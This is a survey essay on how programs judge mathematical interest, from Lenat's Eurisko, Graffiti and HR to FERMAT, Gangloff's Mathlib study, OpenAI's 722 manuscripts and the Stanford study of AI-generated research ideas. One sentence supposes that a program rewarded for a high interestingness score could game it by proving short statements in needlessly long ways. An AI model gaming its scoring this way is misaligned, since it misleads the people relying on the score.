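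Eurisko did less well in mathematics. It began with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered another thousand in about 500 hours. It rated 200 of these as interesting, and people who looked at them later agreed. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. Eurisko could check a conjecture against examples, as AM had, but mathematics offered no outside test of whether a concept mattered, comparable to a battle result or a running time.

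The missing test is only one possible explanation. Lenat suggests that mathematicians had already made the worthwhile discoveries in elementary mathematics, or that he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. Traveller fleets and three-dimensional chips were both almost unexplored and easy to test, so comparing them with mathematics can't separate these causes. He admits that his explanation of where Eurisko works is circular, since he drew it from the successes and failures it is meant to explain.

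### How much of the judging Lenat did

Lenat usually let Eurisko run overnight. Every 12 hours or so of machine time, he reviewed the results of the fleet runs, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". His taste therefore directly affected the ratings, and a good rule he couldn't understand was at a disadvantage. He credited the tournament win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and said neither could have won alone. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion of whether ordinary search could have won, thinks even 40% is probably too generous to the program.

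Lenat's paper reports no run without his pruning and no comparison with a simpler search that used the same battle simulator. He argues that there were far too many possible fleets for systematic or random search. That is a good argument against trying every fleet, but it doesn't rule out a program that makes small changes and keeps whatever wins. The tournament gives mixed evidence on how hard the winning design was to find. Almost all the entrants missed it, as did the game's designers with their mathematical model, but the fleet that came second in 1981 was a less extreme version of the same idea.

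Eurisko's simulated evolution experiment comes closer to a controlled comparison. The simulated animals barely improved when their mutations were random, but improved quickly when learned rules made related changes together, such as thicker fur and more body fat. Lenat gives no figures for this, and the comparison tests the rules for proposing changes more than the ratings.

### The recovered code and Haase's rebuild

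For decades outsiders couldn't examine Eurisko, and Lenat said he had kept no copy. In November 2023 a programmer searched for filenames from Lenat's AM thesis and found Lenat's old files in a public archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. The files had been behind a password until Lenat's death, as white-flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. In 2024 another programmer ran Eurisko, almost unchanged, on Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat wrote it for.

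Eurisko was a real, working program, and anyone can now inspect its code. Recovering the code has not confirmed the program's famous results. The repository *EURISKO*, by seveno4, explains how to compile and run it but does not report reproducing Eurisko's fleet or chip designs. The Traveller players' thread *Eurisko lives* says that the people working on the code promised to release the Traveller part later.

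Ken Haase at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had made an earlier check by building a program called Cyrano from Lenat's descriptions, some conversations with Lenat and a few hours of using Eurisko. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) reports that a prototype with most of Eurisko's control structure and representation reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. This independently supports the basic method, but not Eurisko's results with fleets or chips, which Haase did not try to reproduce.

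Rebuilding the program also led Haase to a different explanation of why AM had stalled. *Discovery Systems: From AM to CYRANO* (1987) examines the rule that took AM from "same size" to numbers by replacing every element of a list with the symbol T. The rule recognised only a few simple changes to lists, and the numbers it produced no longer had the structure it needed, so AM never used it again. Haase's remedy was to require that a program be able to build further concepts from its new ones, using the same process that made them.

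Cyrano was much less helpful for choosing among concepts. Haase dropped Eurisko's system of priorities and had Cyrano work through groups of related tasks, sometimes in random order. He wrote in 1987 that generating possible concepts was relatively straightforward, but that the program had not yet advanced far enough for him to learn from it how to prune them. He had added one filter, which tried out a new way of sorting things on a random sample and rejected it if the resulting classes overlapped so much that they hardly distinguished anything. The filter could remove uninformative concepts, but it could not identify which of the informative ones a mathematician would care about.

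## Measuring what mathematicians find interesting

In the late 1950s, before AM, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that produced so many theorems in a few hours that he didn't try to analyse them. Larson and Van Cleemput (2015), in *Automated Conjecturing I*, contrast Wang's program with Graffiti, the first program whose conjectures led to published research. Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s.

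### Graffiti and the strongest conjecture

Graffiti made conjectures in graph theory, the study of networks of points joined by lines. Mathematicians describe a graph by numbers called invariants, such as the number of points or the largest number of lines that meet at one point. Graffiti stored a collection of graphs with their invariants, formed inequalities between invariants, and kept as conjectures those that held for every stored graph.

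Most such inequalities are dull, and more than half of the early program consisted of rules for deleting them. DeLaVina describes several of these rules in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*. One deleted any inequality that followed from two others, as A ≤ C follows from A ≤ B and B ≤ C. Another dropped a conjecture about a special class of graphs if it also held for a wider class. A third favoured inequalities between unrelated kinds of quantity. Fajtlowicz still chose by hand which conjectures to announce, and said he held many back because he could not estimate their value.

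In the early 1990s he added the Dalmatian heuristic, which accepts a new bound on an invariant only if it holds for every stored object and, for at least one of them, is tighter than every bound already accepted. Larson and Van Cleemput illustrate it with lower bounds on the number of primes up to x. The stored objects are 5, which has three primes up to it, and 16, which has six.

| Candidate lower bound | Value at 5 (at most 3) | Value at 16 (at most 6) | Outcome |
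|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of digits | 5 | 7 | Rejected as false |
| Number of different prime factors | 1 | 1 | Accepted |
| Number of divisors | 2 | 5 | Accepted, and replaces the previous bound |
| Square of the number of prime factors | 1 | 1 | Rejected, because it adds nothing |
| Prime factors plus divisors | 3 | 6 | Accepted, and exact for both numbers |

The program tried four other candidates, all false at 5, and stopped after the last row because no bound could do better on these two numbers. The surviving conjecture is false in general. It fails at 6, where the number of prime factors (two) plus the number of divisors (four) is 6, but only three primes are less than or equal to 6. A user would add 6 to the stored objects and run the program again.

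The rule also keeps the number of conjectures from exceeding the number of objects, because each accepted conjecture has to be the best one for at least one object. *The Optimist* (2024), which describes a later program of the same kind, credits the rule with making Graffiti's conjectures fewer and more relevant.

By 2004 Graffiti's conjectures had inspired about eighty papers, but most of those papers concerned the version without the Dalmatian heuristic. Two of its best-known conjectures also predate the heuristic. They state that a connected graph's average distance and its radius are each no larger than its independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Mathematicians proved both. A later program that used the heuristic found them again, so the heuristic would not have excluded them.

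Graffiti probably succeeded largely because mathematicians already wanted bounds on the independence number, which is very hard to compute. Larson, in *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making*, finds that a program's success correlates strongly with whether its designer aimed it at existing questions. The Dalmatian heuristic measures what a statement adds to those already stored, but a person has to decide which quantity is worth bounding and supply what the field already knows. In one run, Larson and Van Cleemput's program rediscovered a standard bound, which it would have rejected if they had first given it the known theorems.

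### HR's scores

HR, a program from the late 1990s, invented concepts as well as conjectures. It stored each concept as a table of examples and had ten rules for turning old tables into new ones. One concept could often lead to about 20 others, so HR needed scores to decide which to develop. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, describe them:

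- Novelty: a concept sorts the stored examples into groups, and its score falls each time another concept produces the same grouping.
- Surprisingness: when HR conjectures that two concepts are equivalent, it counts the earlier concepts used to build them and takes the share that went into only one of the two. If one was built from A, B and C and the other from B, C, D and E, the score is 3/5.
- Applicability: the share of stored examples that a concept covers.
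- Comprehensibility: the fewer earlier concepts went into building a concept, the higher its score.

HR added up its scores for a concept using weights chosen by the user, so the formula didn't fix how much each quality mattered, or even whether it counted for or against the concept. Colton and colleagues give the example of even primes, which one program might rate as interesting because it can conjecture that 2 is the only one, and another might rate as dull because there is only one example. HR also had a score that favoured concepts with small tables, which tend to have low applicability, while another program in Colton and colleagues' survey discarded concepts with few examples.

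HR found 14 number sequences missing from the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences, and all but one were believed to be new. It also conjectured that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, then the count of its divisors is also prime, which is true and mildly surprising. But a sequence's absence from an encyclopedia is weak evidence of its significance. Colton and colleagues warn that scores computed as soon as a concept appears are crude. Their example is Fermat's last theorem, which could have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had been easy to prove.

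Nobody had checked most of these scores against mathematicians' judgement. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, list eight similar filters and call them speculative. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible theorem-producing program, whether it finds interesting theorems. They conclude that the task needs heuristics and surveys of experts. The surveys are a good idea, but the proof is a weak reason for them, because it concerns whole programs and doesn't rule out an algorithm that accurately rates individual theorems.

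### FERMAT and a measure written as a program

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-written formula with a search for a better one. Their software environment, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions. It has nine rules for making new definitions, four for making conjectures, and an automatic prover. An interestingness measure is a short Python program that gives a concept a numerical score based on the concept and everything found so far. The scores guide the choice of what to develop next.

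The search method, EvoAbstract, has a language model (GPT-4o-mini) read some of the best measures so far and write new ones. Each new measure guides 16 runs of FERMAT, and its score is the average number of items those runs find from a fixed list. For number theory, the list had 180 concepts and statements from an introductory textbook. For the other subject, a number system with only 27 elements, it had 67. Every eight rounds, the language model extracts useful pieces of code from the best measures and adds them to a library for later programs. FunSearch, an earlier method, works the same way but without the library.

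The final tests used runs of 60 seconds. The table gives the average number of listed items found from three starting points.

| Measure | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Five HR-style scores, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Comprehensibility, the best fixed score | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
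| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

EvoAbstract beat the best fixed score by 17% from the first starting point, and found 2.8 and 1.8 times as many items from the other two. The library made little difference to the final scores. FunSearch did better than EvoAbstract from two of the three starting points, and EvoAbstract's lead on basic arithmetic is small compared with the variation between its four runs (a standard deviation of 10.5). Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the library sped up early progress but later made the new programs too similar.

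The comparison favours the learned measures, because the search selected them for finding items on the same lists that the final test used, while the fixed scores were not selected this way. A fairer test would use a list from a branch of mathematics that was not used in the search. The novelty score also did no better than random choice, but its formula, as printed, gives a higher score to a concept that matches more of the existing ones. This is the reverse of HR's rule, so the result may be weak evidence about novelty.

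The best result covers only 13% of the number-theory list. Using the learned measures, FERMAT got from zero, successor and equality to addition, multiplication and divisibility, and from basic arithmetic to powers and primes. It found few of the listed conjectures, and the measures often rated equality so highly that the program filled up with redundant statements. The measures give high scores to concepts that lead quickly to a textbook's contents, which may not be the ones that lead to good new mathematics.

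### Predicting which theorems people single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, starts from choices that mathematicians have already made. The main data come from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. Gangloff kept 237,115 theorems written by people and gave each one three yes-or-no labels:

- Marked: the notes at the top of the theorem's file list it as a main result. This applies to 3,205 theorems.
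- Listed: one of four lists links to it. They include a well-known list of 100 theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named: the theorem's own description calls it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. This applies to 1,684 theorems.

The labels hardly overlap. Of the theorems that are marked or listed, only 3% are both. The largest overlap, between listed and named theorems, is 10%.

Gangloff then computed 15 features that are available as soon as somebody has proved a theorem. Features of the statement include its length, its number of hypotheses, how improbable its wording is under a language model, and how much it differs from earlier results. Features of the proof include its length relative to the statement and its height, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on. Another feature measures how widely the proof draws on different subfields.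 If a share pₖ of the results it uses comes from subfield k, the feature is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 0 for a single subfield and 2 for an even split among four.

A theorem's score is a weighted sum of its features. Each feature enters as a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so the length of an algebra proof is compared only with that of other algebra proofs. Gangloff fitted the weights separately for each label and tested them on files left out of the fitting. The judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rated each theorem's significance from 0 to 9 without seeing the theorem's name. The results are AUROCs, which give the probability that a singled-out theorem outranks one from the same subfield that was not singled out.

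| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use only | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature does as well as all of them combined. The features also beat the judge on all three labels, but they include facts about the proof, which the judge did not see. On about 24,000 theorems where the judge did see the proof, the two were statistically tied on marked and named theorems, and the judge was ahead on listed ones, 0.820 to 0.775. Combining the features with the judge still helped, which suggests that they pick up partly different things. The judge is an open model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence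 of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

Because marked theorems are rare, a reader using these scores would still have to sort through many unmarked ones. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow normal curves with the same spread, then at an AUROC of 0.783, a cut-off that passes 1% of the unmarked theorems would pass about 11% of the marked ones. The reader would get about 2,700 theorems, of which about 360, or 13%, would be marked. That is roughly ten times the rate in the whole library, but the cut-off would miss most of the main results.

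When Gangloff gave the model the number of later proofs that used each theorem, along with related measures, the AUROCs barely changed (0.000, +0.003 and −0.001). Theorems used in later proofs are somewhat more likely to be singled out, but the statement and proof already contain that information. A program that has to judge a theorem before anyone has used it therefore loses little by not having these measures. The result also shows that people single out theorems for reasons other than how often later proofs rely on them, since a technical lemma can support hundreds of proofs without appearing on anyone's list.

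### Shared taste and individual taste

Gangloff next asked how far the three labels reflect the same preferences, by fitting one shared set of weights plus a small adjustment for each label. The share of the signal that the common weights retain is

(AUROC with the shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the label's own weights − 0.5).

This is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, for marked theorems, 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems that have a short statement but a long proof, build on a long chain of earlier results, draw on several subfields in their proofs, and differ from earlier results.

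These percentages are slightly inflated because Gangloff fitted the shared weights to all three labels at once. Learning weights from one label and applying them to another is a harder test. Weights learned from named theorems alone rank marked theorems with an AUROC of 0.706, which retains 73% of the signal. The preferences are still similar, but the theorems people name are an imperfect guide to the ones they call main results.

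Weights fitted separately to each subfield predicted slightly worse than pooled weights, by 0.010 to 0.026, and they brought no gain across about 30 categories of research papers either. Separate weights are noisier because they are fitted to fewer examples, so they could miss small differences between subfields. The percentiles also remove some differences in advance, such as a subfield's general preference for longer proofs. Subfields therefore have no distinct tastes that these features can detect, but they may still value different things.

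Individual authors differed in which results they favoured, but these differences added little to prediction. For 500 prolific authors, Gangloff treated the theorems stated in a paper's introduction as the author's choices, split each author's papers into two halves, and estimated a personal adjustment from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category. Authors differed most consistently in how strongly they favoured results with a tall chain beneath them. Knowing an author's adjustment improved the AUROC on that author's other papers by only 0.008.

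### From "singled out" to "interesting"

All of this measures what people single out. To treat it as a measure of interestingness, Gangloff assumes that the more interesting a group finds a theorem, the more likely the group is to single it out. The assumption has obvious exceptions, since famous authors get more attention, a name goes to whoever was first, and a curriculum includes theorems that are easy to teach. Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different labels. Fame influences names but not which results a file's notes list as the main ones, so a pattern found in all three labels is unlikely to come from any one distortion.

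The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address distortions that all the labels share. A theorem's place in an exposition may cause one. A file usually builds up to its main result through a series of lemmas, so the main result will have a taller chain beneath it whether or not anyone finds it exciting. Gangloff found that a theorem's position in its file added at most 0.01 to the AUROC once the other features were included. Position may hardly matter, or height may already capture it.

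Another shared influence is the canon, the body of results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on listed theorems to its knowledge of the canon. The lead was about the same on the undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of famous theorems, which suggests that the judge was not just recognising famous statements. The canon reflects historical accidents as well as what mathematicians have found valuable, and a judge that has learned it will reproduce both. The canon also gives little guidance about new theorems.

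A test on recent papers partly addresses this. Gangloff took 1,418 papers posted after the language models involved were released and tried to predict which results the authors had put in their introductions. The judge's AUROC was 0.702, higher than its 0.674 on older papers, so it wasn't relying on having seen the papers in training. The features reached only 0.590, because ordinary papers leave most of a proof's dependencies unstated. Predicting which individual results later papers would cite was harder. On older papers, the judge and features together reached 0.601, lower than the 0.625 reached using the authors' own presentation (whether a result was in the introduction, and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma).

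The pattern also held in two other libraries of computer-checked proofs, with one exception. In one of them, Metamath, Mathlib's shared weights picked out the 100 famous theorems nearly as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But for results named after something other than a person, they scored 0.416, worse than chance. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, which have short proofs and depend on few earlier results. The weights give high scores to achievements that build on a lot of earlier work, but their scores are too low for the simple facts that everything else depends on.

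Experts say they value more than these features. Gangloff cites a 2026 survey about geometry theorems that found six considerations: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, beauty, and historical or teaching value. The library data represent some of these only crudely and leave out applied mathematicians and the scientists who use mathematics.

### Whether the findings carry over to machine-made theorems

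Unlike a program's raw output, every theorem in Mathlib is there because somebody thought it worth writing down and others agreed to include it. The features may also mean something different in a program's output. A long proof by a person suggests that no short one was easy to find, whereas a program may produce a long proof because it searches inefficiently. If developers rewarded a program for a high score, it could get one by proving a short statement in a needlessly long way.

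Gangloff's closest test of machine-made mathematics used 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of each, and an automatic prover proved many of them. The features and the judge were each used to pick the original from a group, typically of six statements. The features first appeared to succeed 55% of the time, but most of this came from how well each statement fitted the text before it, which people had written to lead up to the original. With that information removed, the features picked the original 33% of the time and the judge 34%, compared with 21% for guessing. The weights fitted to the features also did not reliably rank the original above kinds of variant left out of the fitting. When Gangloff left out special cases and removed features that gave away how a variant was made, the weights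 ranked the original above a special case in only 16% of pairs.

The features can separate a main theorem from an ordinary lemma, but they are poor at identifying the right version of the theorem. This is a serious weakness because a program that explores mathematics produces many near-duplicates. Gangloff suggests comparing versions by what each one helps to prove.

New definitions need a similar approach. For Mathlib's main definitions, the features available at the start reached an AUROC of only 0.609 and the judge reached 0.549, while later use reached 0.677. Gangloff also found that a definition's form gave almost no indication of how much people would later use it. An exploring program may therefore have to keep a new definition provisionally and see what the definition helps it prove, much as AM raised a concept's Worth score when that concept led to something.

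## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

A program that explores mathematics on its own has to decide what is worth proving. OpenAI largely avoided this problem by giving an unreleased model questions that people had already asked. On October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the computing for an average result cost $100 to $1,000.

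The model therefore produced results on about 9% of the problems it tried. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the full solutions cover about 6% of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The difference is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the problems on each list were.

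### Who decided what was worth solving

It is unclear who chose the 4,000 problems or by what criteria. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Aaronson says in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released the results on the group's recommendation, but this does not mean that the group chose the problems.

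OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. This groups papers on the same problem but doesn't show which family to read first. The company had said more about importance in August, when it released only ten results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that all ten problems are of substantial interest to their own communities and that several are of broad interest across mathematics.

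Leech and colleagues checked the October release against an outside ranking of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics and counted 90 of them among the apparent proofs. If each of the 90 belongs to a different family, about a quarter of the results concern problems on that list. But AI systems compiled the ranking and may have relied heavily on how famous each problem is.

Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The figure of 4,000 gives a rough failure rate, but a breakdown by importance would be more useful, because a model that solved 9% of both the central and the minor problems could have the same overall rate as one that solved almost none of the central problems.

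### What a proof checker settles

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. As Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen more needed repairs within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but they include only those in which somebody had already found a fault.

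None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with code in Lean, a proof-checking language. Around 45% of the 722 did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena. Lean would have rejected an argument broken by a wrong sign. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem stated in the code follows from the definitions in the code, unless Lean has a bug that lets invalid proofs through. It has had one such bug.

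Somebody still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one in the manuscript. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The two-line version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as a properly written statement, although it would reject any proof of it. Including a condition that nothing can satisfy is a more dangerous mistake, because the statement is then true for trivial reasons and Lean will accept a trivial proof.

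The two versions are easier to compare when Mathlib already covers more of the subject. One of the strongest October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which Mathlib defines, and takes nine lines to state. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of supporting code. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. That is reasonable evidence, because a mistake in the list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

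For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. Manuscript 194, for example, gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the manuscript's Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls impressive but not the headline result. There was a similar gap in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but that the accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many.

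Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 on the same terms as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The other things a mathematician would want to know about a theorem need different evidence:

| Question | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the theorem in the code follow? | Running Lean on the code |
| Is it the theorem in the manuscript? | Reading the statement and every definition it uses |
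| Is it new? | Searching the literature |
| Does the proof explain why it is true? | Understanding the proof |
| Does it lead anywhere? | Waiting to see what people do with it |

Even running Lean can require a powerful computer. Xena describes running out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. But for ordinary papers, checking has become much easier. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how mathematicians can verify their own results with a subscription to a leading AI model. As more of them do so, a Lean proof will become less useful for deciding which correct theorems to read.

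### The results that people singled out

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, highlighted several results the day after the release. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is computationally intractable (NP-hard). Another showed that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory. He also chose faster methods for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which broke a barrier dating from the 1960s, and a positive answer to a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007.

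He could have given most of his reasons before anyone had a proof, because they concerned how long a question had been open, how many people had worked on it, and what would follow from the answer. The quantum result is partly an exception, because it was the opposite of what most specialists had expected. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but considered this a poor objection to them.

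Leech and colleagues rated individual results separately for significance, originality, follow-up work and practical use, and these ratings differed sharply for the result on the zeta function. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a strip of width 1. The model proved in a 199-page manuscript that none lies more than 3/8 from that line, ruling out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver along each edge.

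Leech and colleagues said that if the proof was right, the result's significance was unprecedented, because many theorems that had depended on an unproved assumption would now hold outright. Four other manuscripts in the release already cited the result. On originality, though, Leech and colleagues quoted the verdict "nothing much", since the manuscript describes its own contribution as making two existing methods work together. They rated its practical value at zero. According to OpenAI, the manuscript did not come from the standard procedure, so it was also not typical of the release.

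The bound was the best known for only 45 days. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which was found with Anthropic's models and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls warning a dinner companion the night before not to assume that a proof was still years away. The October theorem is still true, but people who had used it could now substitute a stronger one. Its remaining value is probably in its methods, which Leech and colleagues had thought less remarkable than the result.

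Another manuscript concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, and the manuscript extends the negative answer to fractions. The 62-page manuscript depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Readers would therefore need to check all three manuscripts before trusting it, since an error in either of the others could invalidate it, just as one sign error had led to the removal of three manuscripts.

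Barnette's conjecture, problem 180 in the release, has a smaller following. The conjecture is that every network of a certain kind has a closed route that visits each point exactly once. Willison (2026) quotes Jake Boggan, who spent thousands of hours on it, on and off, over 24 years. Boggan had enjoyed the work, and the news of a proof made him sad. A problem can evidently matter a great deal to someone without being central to mathematics, and some of its value to people comes from trying to solve it.

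### How the reading went

On October 7 Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career and began reading the manuscript on it the first night. She called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one key component was supposed to guarantee, it pieced together an answer from statements scattered through the manuscript. She still learned that the proof used a strange new code (a way of representing data with built-in redundancy) and that the manuscript proved the conjecture's main applications separately.

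Other readers had similar trouble. According to a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on to other mathematicians in mid-October, most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. The commenter predicted that people would eventually understand the proofs and write readable versions, but that this would take time. Claude had already written a clearer version of the Unique Games proof at someone's request. Such rewrites could save specialists a lot of work, but the original Lean proof does not guarantee that the new version is right.

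Five weeks after the release, people had not systematically compared the Lean statements with the manuscripts, according to Xena, although comparing them is much quicker than understanding the proofs. At one manuscript a week, a single reader would need about 14 years to read all 722.

No single reader has to do that, because the problems belong to many different fields. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) links to five manuscripts on percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in random networks. They include work on problems he had tried to solve in the 1990s and 2000s, so he already knew why they mattered. AM's odd concepts had no such readers, but some people are already interested in a well-known problem. The manuscripts most likely to go unread are therefore those on problems that few people still work on. Some of those problems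 are probably minor, while others may only be out of fashion.

### How much judgement a list of open problems contains

OpenAI counted only 63% of the problems as fully solved, so Häggström overstated the results when he described every manuscript as solving a famous and high-prestige problem. There is still a good argument for giving weight to known problems, because somebody thought each one worth stating and others thought it worth repeating. dlscience (2026), which introduces a collection of recent conjectures, describes a conjecture as a direct call to the community to investigate a notable claim. The people who posed these problems also didn't know what an AI system would find easy. A program that invents its own theorems can drift towards whatever its scoring rule rewards, but it can't change a question that someone posed in 1960.

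The same collection contains 890 conjectures from papers uploaded between February 2 and March 17, 2026, or about 20 a day, which shows that the bar for posing a conjecture can be low. At that rate, researchers would produce 4,000 in less than seven months. Many must be small questions that arose during other work, and a small question can stay open for decades because nobody tries very hard to answer it.

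The research organisation Epoch AI faced this problem when AI systems began solving some of the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* asks whether the solved ones were mathematically significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch therefore used mathematicians' opinions to sort its own collection of open problems into tiers of significance. A problem's inclusion in a list is evidence that it deserves some attention, but choosing among the listed problems takes further judgement. Leech and colleagues' figures suggest that even the problems OpenAI's model solved vary widely in significance. The researchers put at least three at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, while about three quarters of the 372 were outside the AI-made top 500.

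The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the whole release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that anyone may try to solve an open problem, including a company that mathematicians dislike. He is right, and publishing a conjecture fairly clearly invites others to try to solve it. But people who pose a problem often want the understanding they expect from a proof as well as the answer. Aaronson also thinks mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in these manuscripts once they understood them. If so, much of the value of the October release depends on work that readers have barely started.

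Few fields outside mathematics have long lists of precisely stated questions, and fewer still have a program that can confirm an answer. A researcher who asks a model for new project ideas usually has to judge each proposal before anyone knows whether it will work.

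## The Stanford studies of AI research ideas before and after execution

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) of Stanford University tested whether experts would prefer a language model's research proposals to those of other experts. They recruited 104 people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language. Forty-nine wrote one proposal each, and 79 reviewed proposals without knowing their source (24 did both). The group later had other researchers carry out some of the proposals, so it could compare a proposal's scores before and after execution.

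All the ideas were about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions rather than retraining it. Si and colleagues chose prompting because one person can test such an idea in a few months without expensive hardware.

### How the idea generator worked

The generator used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each of seven topics, such as coding, safety and factual accuracy, it went through five steps:

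1. Retrieval: the model searched an academic database for up to 120 papers. It scored them for relevance, for whether they reported experiments, and for whether they could inspire new projects.
2. Seed ideas: it wrote 4,000 short ideas. Each prompt contained six example ideas, ten papers drawn at random from the best of the retrieved ones, and the titles of its earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.
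3. Removing duplicates: a program measured how similar the ideas were in meaning and discarded near-repeats (those with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical).
4. Expansion: the model turned the remaining ideas into full proposals.
5. Ranking: the model compared proposals in pairs over five rounds. A proposal earned a point for each win and met others with similar totals, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

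Only about 200 of the 4,000 seed ideas on a topic, or 5%, were distinct. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model kept writing, so another 4,000 would have added few new ones. If the quality of ideas follows a normal curve, the best of 4,000 independent ideas is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is about 2.7 above it. Repetition therefore removes only about a quarter of the possible gain over an average idea, and a poor ranker could easily lose more.

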